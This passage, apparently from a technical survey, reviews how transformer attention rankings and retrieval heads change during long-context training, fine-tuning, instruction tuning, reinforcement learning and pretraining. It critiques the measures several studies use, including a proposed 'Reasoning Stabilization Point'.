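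Each model first trained on 100 billion tokens in sequences of 4,096, then on 8 billion more in sequences of 262,144. The second stage had two versions, which started from the same checkpoint. Full training updated every parameter. Frozen training kept the attention projections fixed (the matrices that produce queries, keys and values and the matrix that combines the heads' outputs) and updated the other 83.4% of the parameters. Tokui and colleagues did three independent runs of each design.

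They then compared the token rankings of each final checkpoint with those of the pretrained one, using the needle-retrieval examples and the capped rank correlation (K = 10,000) described earlier.

### Why rankings change when the projections are frozen

Attention weights can still change when the projections are frozen, because queries and keys also depend on the token representations that enter the layer. The embeddings and the feed-forward networks between attention layers kept training, so these representations changed.

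In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) froze the query and key matrices at their random starting values and trained the rest of the model. On a task that required looking up one of up to 30 key-value pairs, this model reached 97% accuracy, compared with 100% for an ordinary transformer. A variant with random, fixed attention weights reached only 11%. Changing the inputs to the frozen query and key matrices was therefore enough to produce useful attention patterns.

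The models of Tokui and colleagues could also reorder tokens through their normalization layers. Each head rescales its query and key to a standard size, then multiplies every component by a learned gain, and frozen training updated these gains. Ignoring the position encoding, the logit of token j is

zⱼ = (1/√d) Σᵢ gᵢ qᵢ kⱼᵢ

where qᵢ and kⱼᵢ are the rescaled components and gᵢ is the product of the query gain and the key gain. Raising every gᵢ by the same factor acts like a lower temperature, but uneven changes can reorder tokens. Suppose a head has two components, and the products qᵢkⱼᵢ are 2 and 1 for token A and 1 and 2.5 for token B. With both gains at 1, the sums are 3 and 3.5, so B ranks first. Doubling only the first gain gives 5 and 4.5, and A moves ahead.

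### Reordering, sharpening and retrieval

Full training reordered tokens more than frozen training did. The differences between head dimensions were small and did not consistently follow retrieval performance. At 64,000 tokens, the 256-dimensional models reordered tokens more than the 512-dimensional ones under both kinds of training, despite lower overall retrieval scores. Tokui and colleagues plot the correlations without listing their values, so the direction of these differences is clear but their exact size is not.

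Attention also became more concentrated. At both text lengths and for every head dimension, average entropy was highest before the second stage, lower after frozen training and lowest after full training. The 256- and 512-dimensional models ended with similar entropy, so the average concentration of attention doesn't explain the gap in retrieval between them.

The table shows scores out of 100 on the RULER benchmark, averaged over 13 tasks, seven text lengths from 4,000 to 256,000 tokens, and three runs. The "scaled" column gives scores for the pretrained model with the logit scaling described earlier, which improves its long-context performance without further training.

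| Head dimension | Pretrained | Pretrained, scaled | After frozen training | After full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18.9 | 29.1 | 29.1 | 31.3 |
| 256 | 17.8 | 29.6 | 33.6 | 35.5 |
| 512 | 23.5 | 31.5 | 38.9 | 41.2 |

Training with the projections frozen changed the score by −0.01, +3.97 and +7.35 points relative to the scaled model, in order of increasing head dimension. Updating the projections as well added 2.19, 1.85 and 2.32 points. The advantage of wide heads therefore appeared without updates to the projections, and those updates helped all three designs about equally. Tokui and colleagues suggest that wide heads help the embeddings and feed-forward networks adapt to long texts. They conclude that their measure of reordering does not fully explain the advantage.

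The gain from frozen training varied widely between runs, from −5.1 to +7.1 points with 128 dimensions and from +1.6 to +11.0 with 512. A t-test on the six gains, allowing unequal variances, gives a p-value of about 0.2, so three runs per design are too few to establish that the gains differ between designs. Models with 3 billion parameters also retrieved best with 512 dimensions, scoring 50.9 against 36.7 with 256 and 35.9 with 128, but that comparison had only one run per design and no frozen version.

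### Could the measure detect a needle rising to the top?

In a needle task, the most useful change a head can make is to move the right token to the top of its ranking. Capped correlation with K = 10,000 barely changes when this happens, because a large K makes it insensitive to single tokens. In a text of 32,768 tokens, the correlation falls by 0.0002 when one needle token rises from beyond rank 10,000 to rank 1, and by only 0.002 when ten needle tokens move together into the top ten.

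Averaging over heads weakens the signal further, because only some heads retrieve needles. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard way to identify these heads. For each token of the answer, a head scores a hit if the token it attends to most is in the needle and matches the token the model is generating. The head's retrieval score is the share of needle tokens it copies in this way, and a head whose score averages at least 0.1 counts as a retrieval head.

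By this criterion, 7% of the full-attention heads in the 128-dimensional models were retrieval heads after full training, compared with 17% in the 256-dimensional models and 26% in the 512-dimensional ones. If ten needle tokens rose to the top in every retrieval head and nothing else changed, the average correlation would fall by about 0.0001 in the narrowest design and 0.0005 in the widest. Any larger fall must come mainly from other tokens. The averages also include different proportions of retrieval heads, which makes comparisons between the three designs harder to interpret.

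The correlation also doesn't distinguish between the needle rising and sinking in the ranking, because it falls in both cases. There is therefore little reason to expect more reordering to mean better retrieval. A more direct test would record the rank of the needle token that holds the next part of the answer, before and after the milestone. This needs no extra annotation because RULER's needle positions are known.

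The rankings and the retrieval gains also start from different baselines. The rankings compare each final checkpoint with the unscaled pretrained model, while the gains of −0.01, 3.97 and 7.35 points start from the scaled model. Measured from the unscaled model, full training raised the scores by 12.3, 17.7 and 17.7 points, so the 256- and 512-dimensional models improved by the same amount. The 256-dimensional models retrieve worse after training because they started lower, so their greater reordering at 64,000 tokens is weaker evidence against a link than it appears. However, these scores average over all lengths and tasks, and the gains at 64,000 tokens could differ.

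Changes in the embeddings and feed-forward networks can also reorder tokens, so better adaptation outside the attention projections does not rule out reordering. In the 128-dimensional models, training with the attention projections frozen raised the average number of retrieval heads from 4 to 7, as did full training. More heads thus gave their largest weight to the right needle token. The average benchmark score still did not rise above that of the scaled pretrained model, so additional retrieval heads did not guarantee better retrieval overall.

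The cautious conclusion that this measure "does not fully explain" the advantage of wide heads is sound, but the results do not show that changes in token ranking are unimportant for retrieval.

### The missing baseline

Tokui and colleagues do not report how much rankings change without the milestone. Frozen training is a useful control for updates to the projections, because both versions start from the same checkpoint and train on the same amount of long text. But it can't separate the effect of long texts from the effect of further training in general.

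The second stage took about 1,900 steps, so a drift baseline would need two pretraining checkpoints that far apart. This baseline could overstate the expected drift, because the learning rate was twice as high during pretraining. A cleaner control would be to train the pretrained model for another 8 billion tokens in sequences of 4,096 tokens, at the second stage's learning rate.

The pretrained model had never trained on texts longer than 4,096 tokens, but the comparison used texts 8 and 16 times as long. The pretrained model's rankings at these lengths may have been poorly organized. Low agreement could then mean that the model learned to rank tokens in long texts for the first time, rather than changing an established order. Repeating the comparison on texts of up to 4,096 tokens would help distinguish these explanations. It would need a smaller K, since a cap of 10,000 has no effect on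 texts that short.

### Retrieval heads mostly stay the same

Many tokens change rank, but the heads that retrieve needles mostly keep this role. Wu and colleagues ran about 600 needle tests on each of several open models and found that only 3% to 6% of heads were retrieval heads. The heads' retrieval scores in a base model had a Pearson correlation above 0.8 with their scores in versions that had undergone context extension, chat training or conversion to a different architecture. Between model families, the correlation was below 0.1. Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads brought every tested model's needle score below 50%, while disabling 50 random heads did much less damage.

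Tokui and colleagues found similar persistence. Across the nine runs of their three designs, the scaled pretrained models had 52 retrieval heads in total, and 51 of them were still retrieval heads after full training. Fourteen new heads also met the criterion after training, one of which replaced the head that was lost.

In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed a much larger model, Hunyuan-A13B, for longer. The model has 1,024 query heads and 80 billion parameters, and it uses 13 billion of those parameters for each token. The team trained it on another 200 billion tokens to extend its context from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. At six checkpoints, they ranked its heads, rather than tokens, by retrieval score.

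| Training interval (billions of tokens) | Top 30 heads in common | Spearman's ρ between head rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 24 | 0.73 |
| 20 to 50 | 29 | 0.92 |
| 50 to 100 | 28 | 0.92 |
| 100 to 150 | 28 | 0.88 |
| 150 to 200 | 28 | 0.89 |

Two unrelated rankings of 1,024 heads would share about one head in their top 30, so even the first interval shows strong persistence. The later intervals let us estimate ordinary drift, which the token study doesn't. Six heads left the top 30 in the first 20 billion tokens, but only one left in the next 30 billion, so the start of long-context training changed the set more than later training did. Part of the early change may have come from the position encoding, because Liang and colleagues also quadrupled the base that controls how quickly it rotates queries and keys with position.

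The table compares only neighbouring checkpoints. The 13 replacements could each have removed a different member of the original set, so at least 17 of the first 30 heads remained at the end. The true number is probably higher, since heads near the cutoff may leave and return.

Liang and colleagues conclude that pretraining largely determines which heads retrieve, and that long-context training then strengthens them. The average score of the original retrieval heads rose during training and correlated with later results on three benchmarks (r = 0.90, 0.85 and 0.62). With only six checkpoints, the last correlation was not statistically significant. Two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither causes the other.

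*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used the same score to follow ten retrieval heads in a 1.2-billion-parameter model. The heads were chosen after about 4 billion tokens of long-context training and followed to about 100 billion. Their average score levelled off after roughly 25 billion tokens, but RULER performance at 32,000 tokens kept improving. For example, the RULER score on a task with several queries rose from 18.8 at the first checkpoint to 45.0 at the last. A stable set of heads with stable scores is therefore not evidence that a model has stopped improving at retrieval.

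### How stable heads can reorder tokens

Head rankings and token rankings can change independently. If every head's retrieval score doubles, the order of the heads stays the same. But if one head's score rises from 0.3 to 0.6, then for at least 30% of the needle tokens, that head now attends most to the correct token when it previously did not. The strengthening that Liang and colleagues observed therefore changes which tokens rank first, even though the set of leading heads is stable.

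The retrieval score also does not measure anything below the top token. If a head ranks the correct needle token first at both checkpoints but completely reorders ranks 2 to 10,000, its retrieval score stays perfect, while its capped correlation falls to about 0.68 in a text of 32,768 tokens. If instead the needle token rises from second to first place for every answer token and nothing else changes, the retrieval score goes from 0 to 1, while the capped correlation stays almost exactly 1.

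Two models can also use the same heads with different success. In *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2024) extended the context windows of two models from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens by fine-tuning them on either real or artificial data. Both kinds of data trained largely the same retrieval heads, but the artificial data was generally less effective. Inserting the activity of shared heads from a strong model into a weak one could improve the weak model's results. Zhao et al. concluded that the right retrieval heads seem necessary for good performance but are not sufficient.

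A stable average can also hide token-to-token changes within a single checkpoint. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded which heads scored a hit at each step as models generated answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads scored a hit per step, but 238 of the 1,024 heads did so at least once. The sets of heads at neighbouring steps had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.28. Comparing these sets between checkpoints at each answer token would show whether the same heads still retrieve the same parts of the needle.

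Which heads count as stable also depends on the scoring rule. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that a score for exact copying may miss heads that help the model paraphrase or reason about a passage. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) used a different criterion to select heads for ranking documents. In Llama-3.1-8B, none of the top eight heads it selected was among the top eight by the needle test. The persistence that Wu and colleagues and Liang and colleagues found therefore applies to heads that copy text, and heads that retrieve by meaning could change to a different degree.

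## Fine-tuning and post-training

Fine-tuning often gives the model a new task, such as labelling a review as positive or negative, whereas in continued pretraining it still predicts the next token. The model is therefore more likely to attend to different tokens after fine-tuning. Researchers first looked for such changes in BERT, a 2018 transformer in which every token can attend to the text on both sides of it. They compared the attention weights directly rather than ranking the tokens.

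### BERT's last layers change most

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, fine-tuned a 12-layer BERT on seven language tasks. For each head, they put all the attention weights for a text into one list and computed the cosine similarity between the lists from before and after fine-tuning. On six of the seven tasks, the last two layers changed most.

They concluded that these two layers hold the task-specific features behind the improvement in scores, which averaged 35.9 points. The scores are weak evidence for this, because part of the improvement may come from training the classifier that turns the model's output into a label. Before fine-tuning, the model labelled 49.1% of movie reviews correctly, about as many as it would have by guessing.

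In *Investigating Learning Dynamics of BERT Fine-Tuning*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern in a 24-layer BERT. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between attention before and after fine-tuning was small in the lower and middle layers and rose sharply in the last ones. They also reset one layer at a time to its pretrained parameters, which barely affected the model's final output for layers in the lower half but changed it more for later layers.

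Some of this pattern would appear even if fine-tuning changed every layer's parameters equally, because each layer takes the output of the layer below as input, so small changes accumulate in higher layers.

Hao and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on each dataset, using a different random seed for each model. On the two larger datasets, the models had similar attention in the lower and middle layers but diverged in the last layers, which had also changed most from the pretrained model. On a small paraphrase dataset, they diverged from about the ninth layer onward. Some of the change in the last layers is therefore specific to the training run.

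The two comparisons can give a rough estimate of how much. Suppose each run moves attention away from the pretrained model by a part that all runs share and an unrelated part of its own. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the change, so

JSD(pretrained, tuned) ≈ shared + specific

JSD(tuned 1, tuned 2) ≈ 2 × specific

The share of the change that is specific to the run is half the divergence between seeds, divided by the divergence from the pretrained model. For example, if the divergence is 0.02 between seeds and 0.04 from the pretrained model, that share is 25%.

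Attention can also change depending on which of the model's representations the classifier uses. In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, to judge whether sentences are grammatical. One version of the classifier used only the final representation of the first token, and the other used the average over all tokens. They then measured attention from the first token.

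When the classifier read only the first token, that token's attention became much more evenly spread in the last three layers, with the largest changes in layers 11 and 12. When the classifier used averaging instead, the changes were small. The first token probably had to gather information from more of the sentence because the classifier could read nothing else. The task was the same in both versions, so the larger change does not show that the task made different words important.

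### Sharpening and reordering can look alike

Mosbach and colleagues used entropy and earth mover's distance. Earth mover's distance is the amount of attention that must move to turn one list of weights into the other, multiplied by how far it must move. Like cosine similarity and Jensen-Shannon divergence, it changes both when the weights sharpen and when their order changes.

Suppose a head gives three neighbouring tokens weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Fine-tuning could triple the logits, which keeps the order, or swap the weights of the top two tokens.

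| Measure | Logits tripled: 0.78, 0.17, 0.05 | Top two swapped: 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity with the start | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (nats) | 0.049 | 0.025 |
| Earth mover's distance (token positions) | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Change in entropy (nats) | −0.39 | 0 |
| Kendall's τ | 1 | 0.33 |

The divergence and the earth mover's distance are about twice as large for the change that preserves the ranking as for the one that swaps two tokens, while cosine similarity is nearly the same for both. Earth mover's distance also depends on the tokens' positions. If the two swapped tokens were 30 positions apart, the distance would be 6 instead of 0.20. The BERT studies therefore show which layers' attention changed most, but any of those layers could have kept most of its token rankings.

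Cosine similarity can also stay high when the ranking changes, because over a whole list of weights it depends mostly on query positions with concentrated attention. A position that gives all its attention to one token adds 1 to the sum of squared weights, while one that spreads it evenly over 100 tokens adds only 0.01. Kovaleva and colleagues found that the markers at the start of BERT's input and the end of each sentence drew far more attention than nouns or negation words. Ordinary words could therefore change places in the ranking with little effect on the similarity.

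Proskurina, Piontkovskaya and Artemova (2023), in *Can BERT eat RuCoLA?*, found a related problem with Jensen-Shannon divergence. They fine-tuned English and Russian models to judge whether sentences are acceptable. As well as measuring the divergence, they linked two tokens whenever the attention weight between them exceeded a threshold, then compared features of the resulting networks, such as the number of links and loops. This method detected changes among small weights that the divergence hardly registered, especially in the first six layers. The lower layers may therefore be less stable than the earlier BERT results suggest. Counting links does not isolate reordering either, because a link can disappear when attention becomes more concentrated on another token.

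### Attention moves between kinds of token

*The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* studies which tokens gain attention in RankLLaMA-7B, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to score how well a document answers a search query. It computes the share of each head's attention that goes to certain kinds of token pair, using 1,000 matching queries and documents. It excludes attention to the first token, which is an attention sink in this model.

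| Kind of token pair | Share of attention after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| A document token attends to a query token | Higher in layers 8 to 22 |
| A token attends to a rare word | Higher in layers 8 to 19, lower from layer 20 |
| A token attends to the same word | Lower from layer 11, but higher in the last layer |

"Rare" covers almost everything except the 180 or so most common words, so the second row mainly separates content words from words such as "the". The rise in the last layer is probably an artefact, because many tokens there attend mostly to themselves.

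The clearest changes came in the middle layers, unlike in BERT, and these layers also mattered most for performance. Full fine-tuning raised NDCG, a measure of ranking quality between 0 and 1, from 0.199 to 0.911. The score still rose by more than 0.4 when attention updates were restricted to six neighbouring layers between 10 and 18. However, the feed-forward networks were updated in every layer, so some of that gain may have come from them.

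The paper then compares windows of six layers across the network. Windows with larger rises in attention to rare words tended to give larger gains when only their attention updates were kept (Spearman's ρ = 0.92). For attention from the document to the query, the correlation was 0.71. Neighbouring windows share five of their six layers, so the 27 windows provide about as much independent evidence as five separate ones. The correlations are consistent with these attention changes improving the model, but the experiment did not test this directly.

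These shares do not distinguish reordering from sharpening either. A rank-based measure would count how often a content word outranks a common word at the same query position.

### Reasoning steps during reinforcement learning

In *ATTNPO*, Nie, Ding and colleagues (2026) use a count of this kind for steps in a model's reasoning. They followed two models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct and short answers. Both models write out their reasoning before giving a final solution.

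For each head, a step's score is the total attention that its tokens receive from the final solution, divided by the number of tokens in the step. Three other language models labelled the steps as essential or redundant, and the researchers kept only the steps on which all three agreed. A head's step ranking accuracy is then

(pairs in which the essential step scores higher) / (all pairs of one essential and one redundant step)

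Most heads scored at or below chance (0.5), but a few exceeded 0.9, and the best reached 0.95 in the smaller model and 0.96 in the larger.

The researchers measured every head's accuracy before reinforcement learning and again after 500 and 1,000 training steps. The table gives the Pearson correlations between these accuracies, with each head as one data point.

| Model | Start and step 500 | Start and step 1,000 |
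|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 7 billion parameters | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Heads that separated essential from redundant steps well therefore mostly continued to do so better than other heads. The correlations do not show that tokens, or even reasoning steps, kept their order. Suppose a text has ten essential and ten redundant steps, and a head ranks all the essential ones first. If training reverses the order within each group, the head's accuracy stays at 1, but Kendall's τ between its step rankings before and after training is only 0.05.

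A Pearson correlation also does not detect changes that affect all heads in proportion. If every head's distance from 0.5 were halved, the correlation would be 1 even though the best heads had become much less accurate. Interpreting the correlations therefore also requires the accuracies at each checkpoint.

Stability matters here because ATTNPO uses the attention of three heads, chosen before training, to decide how much each reasoning step counts in training. On six mathematics benchmarks, the smaller model's answers averaged 3,114 tokens with this method and 4,046 with the same rewards but no step scores. Accuracy was almost the same, at 61.8% and 62.2%.

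Nie and colleagues also tested whether the scores identify useful steps. They took reasoning that had led to correct answers on difficult competition problems, ranked its steps by the best head's attention scores, and deleted some before the model wrote a new solution. Deleting the lowest-scoring 30% had little effect, while deleting the highest-scoring 30% reduced success, so that head's scores did carry information about which steps were important.

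### The Reasoning Stabilization Point

Dhayalkar proposes a way to find the epoch at which a model's token ranking settles during fine-tuning. The method ranks tokens by gradient times input, not attention weight. It multiplies each token's input vector by the gradient of the correct label's score and takes the size of the result. Because this drops the sign, a token can switch from supporting a label to opposing it without changing rank.

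The experiments used two small transformers, DistilBERT and MiniLM, and two tasks. In SST-2, the model labels movie-review sentences as positive or negative, and in QNLI it decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Each model trained for five epochs with three random seeds. Drift, written Dₜ, is the average of 1 − ρ, where ρ is Spearman's coefficient between the token rankings at epochs t − 1 and t. The Reasoning Stabilization Point is the first epoch t at which the average of Dₜ and Dₜ₊₁ is no higher than the median drift value in the run.

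The formula gave epoch 3 in all 24 runs, half of which used training data with a planted shortcut. Dhayalkar interprets this as evidence that token importance becomes stable early in training. However, the formula gives epoch 3 for any five-epoch run in which drift falls steadily.

Five epochs give four drift values, D₂ to D₅. If each is lower than the one before, the median lies halfway between the middle two:

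median = (D₃ + D₄)/2

At epoch 2, the average is (D₂ + D₃)/2. This is above the median because D₂ is larger than D₄. At epoch 3, the average is (D₃ + D₄)/2, which is exactly the median, so the rule selects epoch 3. The sizes of the drift values make no difference, as three invented runs show:

| Run | D₂ | D₃ | D₄ | D₅ | Median | Stabilization point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow decline | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 3 |
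| Almost no decline | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.885 | 3 |
| Early collapse | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 3 |

In the second run, the rankings at neighbouring epochs have a correlation of only about 0.1, so they have not stabilized. The decline need not be steady. When D₂ is the largest value, the answer is 3 unless D₃ is the smallest and D₂ + D₃ is no larger than D₄ + D₅.

The stabilization point also depends on how long training lasts. With a steady decline, an 11-epoch run stabilizes at epoch 6 and a 21-epoch run at epoch 11. Adding six epochs to a five-epoch run would therefore move its stabilization point from epoch 3 to epoch 6, even with the first five epochs unchanged. Dhayalkar describes drift as staying below the threshold for the whole window, but the formula uses the window's average. Under the stricter wording, a steady five-epoch decline would always put the stabilization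 point at epoch 4.

The main result therefore adds almost nothing to the observation that drift was highest at first. The accuracy comparison has the same weakness. On the original data, accuracy at the stabilization point was 0.2 to 1.0 percentage points below that of the best epoch. Because that point was always epoch 3, the comparison shows only that three epochs of training were nearly enough.

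Choosing a threshold in advance would make the method informative. With a threshold of 0.05, the first two invented runs would not stabilize within five epochs, and the third would still stabilize at epoch 3. The threshold could be based on baseline disagreement, such as the average 1 − ρ between models fine-tuned with different seeds.

### What the drift curves can show

The drift curves are more informative than the stabilization point. They show that token rankings changed less between later epochs than between early ones. This could mean that the model had come to rely on a consistent set of tokens, but smaller parameter updates late in training would have the same effect.

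Small drifts between neighbouring epochs can also add up. If the changes in successive epochs are unrelated, correlations of 0.9 between neighbours imply a correlation of only about 0.66 between epochs 1 and 5. Comparing each epoch with the first, as well as with the previous one, would reveal this.

The curves also begin too late to show the full effect of fine-tuning, because they start at D₂, which compares epoch 1 with epoch 2. Gradient times input requires a label score, and the pretrained model has no trained classifier to produce one. Attention weights exist before fine-tuning, so attention rankings could be used to compare the pretrained model with epoch 1. The DistilBERT models of Caraker and colleagues would have allowed this comparison.

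In a replication, padding could hide changes in the attention ranking. Models often pad short texts with empty tokens to a fixed length, here 128, and those tokens have no effect on the output. If the ranking includes the padding for a 19-token sentence, the 109 empty tokens tie for last place at every epoch. Even a random reshuffle of the real tokens would then give an average ρ of about 0.99.

### The planted shortcut

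In a second experiment, Dhayalkar added an artificial marker to the start of about 80% of the training examples. Each label had its own marker, so a model could predict the label from the marker instead of the text. The validation examples had no markers. Dhayalkar tracked the marker's average share of the total gradient-times-input score on 200 marked training examples.

This share peaked around epoch 3, while validation accuracy remained fairly high, so someone who saw only the accuracy curve might not suspect a problem. But the best accuracy was 1.3 to 4.4 percentage points lower than that of models trained on the original data.

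The experiment supports tracking a suspicious token's score during training, because the marker's share showed that the models were relying on it. This requires the researcher to already know which token to watch. The experiment does not support using drift or the stabilization point to discover an unknown shortcut. The stabilization point was 3 with and without the marker, and drift was measured on validation examples, which never contained the marker.

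Dhayalkar also suggests that stopping near the stabilization point could help models cope with unfamiliar data. The experiments do not test this, since they measure accuracy only on ordinary validation data.

### Base and instruction-tuned models

Pandere and colleagues asked whether instruction tuning replaces the parts of a model that handle conflicting information or changes how strongly the model uses them. Each prompt contained a false statement, such as the claim that Lionel Messi plays basketball, and the model had to complete a sentence about the same fact. It could follow the prompt or rely on what it had learned in pretraining.

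The rankings cover attention heads, rather than tokens, and connections that each carry the output of one part of the network to a later part. A head's score estimates how much a small change in its output would shift the model between the false answer and the remembered one. The table shows how closely the rankings for the base and instruction-tuned versions agree, measured by rank-biased overlap with p = 0.9 and Kendall's τ-b.

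| Model | Heads: RBO | Heads: τ-b | Connections: RBO | Connections: τ-b | Answers that follow the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 67.5% → 26.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 64.5% → 22.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 87.0% → 36.9% |

For connections, Qwen has the lowest RBO but the highest τ-b. Each model has between 87,000 and 390,000 connections, so τ-b mostly reflects the tail of the list, while RBO mostly reflects the first ten or so. Reporting only τ-b would make Qwen's connections look the most stable of the three models.

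Top-k overlap is the same in all three models, with the base and tuned versions sharing eight of their ten most important connections. If the overlap and RBO values come from the same rankings, most of the gap between the RBO values of 0.53 and 0.83 must come from the order within the top ten. Qwen kept most of its leading connections but changed which of them ranked highest.

The tuned models were much less likely than the base models to follow a short false statement, although the same heads remained important. Pandere and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning adjusts the strength of existing heads rather than building a new mechanism. The difference in behaviour was smaller when a longer, coherent passage supported the false claim. The base models then followed it in 98% to 100% of cases, and the tuned models in 88% to 99%.

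An intervention supports the conclusion about the heads. Suppressing the five heads that most favoured the prompt's answer made the base models 31 to 83 percentage points less likely to follow the false statement, and the tuned models 10 to 34 points less likely. Suppressing five random heads from the upper half of the network changed the rate by 3 points or less on average.

The study has no baseline for ordinary training drift, only comparisons with random sets of heads or connections. The rankings in the table also don't account for the sign of each score, so a head could switch from favouring the prompt to favouring memory without changing rank. Two or three heads in each pair of models made such a switch, according to a separate measure of the heads' roles.

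Both versions receive the same tokens, without a chat template. This makes the rankings comparable, but it tests the tuned models outside their usual format. In the cue experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, changing the format reversed the apparent effect of tuning on behaviour, so the agreement between these rankings could also differ in chat format.

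## Transitions during pretraining

Fine-tuning and continued pretraining start from a model whose attention heads already prefer some tokens to others. Early in pretraining, the heads have no such preferences, so a comparison across that period may show a ranking forming rather than changing. Most studies of these transitions measure how much attention a token receives or how similar two attention patterns are. They do not rank tokens, so any conclusion about rankings is an inference from their results.

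### Nearly even attention

In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) followed Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters through 19 checkpoints each. For each head, they averaged the attention that one vocabulary item gives to another, such as "was" to "October", over many texts and corrected for how often the items occur. They then compared the tables of averages from neighbouring checkpoints using linear CKA, a similarity score that is 1 when two tables have the same structure.

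The similarity between neighbouring checkpoints stayed between 0.99 and 1.00 up to step 64 in the smallest model and step 32 in the other two, although the main text describes all three as stable up to step 128. The loss fell by more than three nats in about the first 100 steps, so the early learning happened mainly outside the attention patterns. The patterns then reorganized between steps 32 and 512, as the similarity fell from 0.99 to 0.71 in the smallest model and from 0.93 to 0.40 in the largest.

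At the start, a head's attention varied across vocabulary items by a factor of only about 1.5 (a standard deviation of about 0.4 in the logarithm of attention), which is what random parameters produce. If the logits in a text of 1,000 tokens vary that little, the most attended token receives about 0.3% of the attention, compared with 0.1% under an even split.

Two early checkpoints may therefore rank tokens almost identically only because the random starting order has not changed yet. Comparing an early checkpoint with a late one can make it seem that training overturned an established order, when the initial order was only weak. If training keeps the random part of every logit and adds an unrelated, content-based part with a standard deviation of 2, then under the normal model used earlier, the logits before and after correlate at 0.20, Kendall's τ is 0.13, and 44% of token pairs flip. If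 the head had started with an established order whose logits had a standard deviation of 2, the same addition would have left τ at 0.50.

Entropy helps distinguish these cases. With 1,000 tokens, the nearly even head starts at 6.83 nats, close to the maximum of 6.91, while the head with an established order starts at about 5. A low rank correlation is weak evidence of reordering when the earlier entropy is close to its maximum.

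Adler and colleagues also tested whether the details of early attention affected predictions. They replaced the heads' outputs with predictions based on the averages, which don't depend on token order. They did this for the 1,000 most common vocabulary items, which cover about 65% of positions. Up to about step 100, the replacement changed the loss by only a few thousandths of a nat. By about 100 billion training tokens, it raised the loss by 2.5 to 2.8 nats in the two larger Pythia models and OLMo-2-7B.

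Some heads stayed close to even attention throughout training. These heads never formed a clear ranking, so including them can lower the average τ over all heads at any stage.

### Why attention to informative words comes late

*Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (Snell, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) explains the delay in two stages. While attention is still even, a translation model can learn from co-occurrence that "Film" in a German sentence tends to go with "movie" in the English one. Attending to "Film" then makes "movie" more probable, so training starts to increase the attention weight on "Film". Until the model has learned this association, training does little to favor one word over another.

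They tested the account on recurrent networks with a single attention layer. In one version, they kept attention uniform across the input words throughout training. They then scored each input word by the probability that the network would give the correct output if it attended only to that word. If the account is right, a normally trained network should attend to the words with high scores.

Their agreement measure uses token ranks, counting a match when the normal network's most attended word is among the top 5% of words by the other score. For context, they trained a second normal network from another seed and recorded its accuracy when its attention first matched the original network's more closely than the word scores did.

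| Dataset | Matches | Expected by chance | Second network's accuracy at that point | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 53% | 5% | 87% | 90% |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 20% | 8% | 78% | 84% |
| Multi30k, English to German | 31% | 7% | 43% | 66% |
| News, Italian to Portuguese | 29% | 6% | 22% | 55% |

Word knowledge learned under uniform attention predicted the most attended word much better than chance. In film reviews, it predicted this word about as well as the attention of a second, nearly fully trained network. In Italian-Portuguese translation, the second network's attention became the better predictor early in training, so word knowledge alone explained less of the final attention.

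The match rates are not directly comparable across datasets because the 5% rule is stricter for short texts. In a sentence of 20 words or fewer, only the top-scoring word counts as a match, while in a 200-word review any of the top ten counts. Snell and colleagues also report Kendall's τ in an appendix.

A copying task provides causal evidence. When every input contained the same 40 words in a different order, co-occurrence could not show which input word matched which output word, and some of the 20 training runs failed to learn to copy. When each input contained 40 words drawn from a set of 60, every run learned to copy. The evidence for transformer heads is indirect, but the long period of stable attention in Pythia is consistent with the same explanation.

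### A head that starts attending to a repeated name

After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should predict "Mary". *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) found that Pythia models prefer "John" for a period early in training. At step 2,000, Pythia-160M chose the correct name in only 31.7% of prompts. Some attention heads already copied the repeated name, but head 9 in layer 8, which later suppresses it, was almost inactive.

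The researchers identified this suppressing head at the end of training. They replaced each head's output with an average and chose the head whose replacement most weakened the preference for the correct name. They then traced it back through earlier checkpoints and did the same in two larger models. The table shows the average attention weight from the last position to the second "John".

| Model | Checkpoint with the lowest accuracy | Next measured checkpoint | End of training |
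|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.009 | 0.849 | 0.934 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.062 | 0.722 | 0.336 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.014 | not reported | 0.527 |

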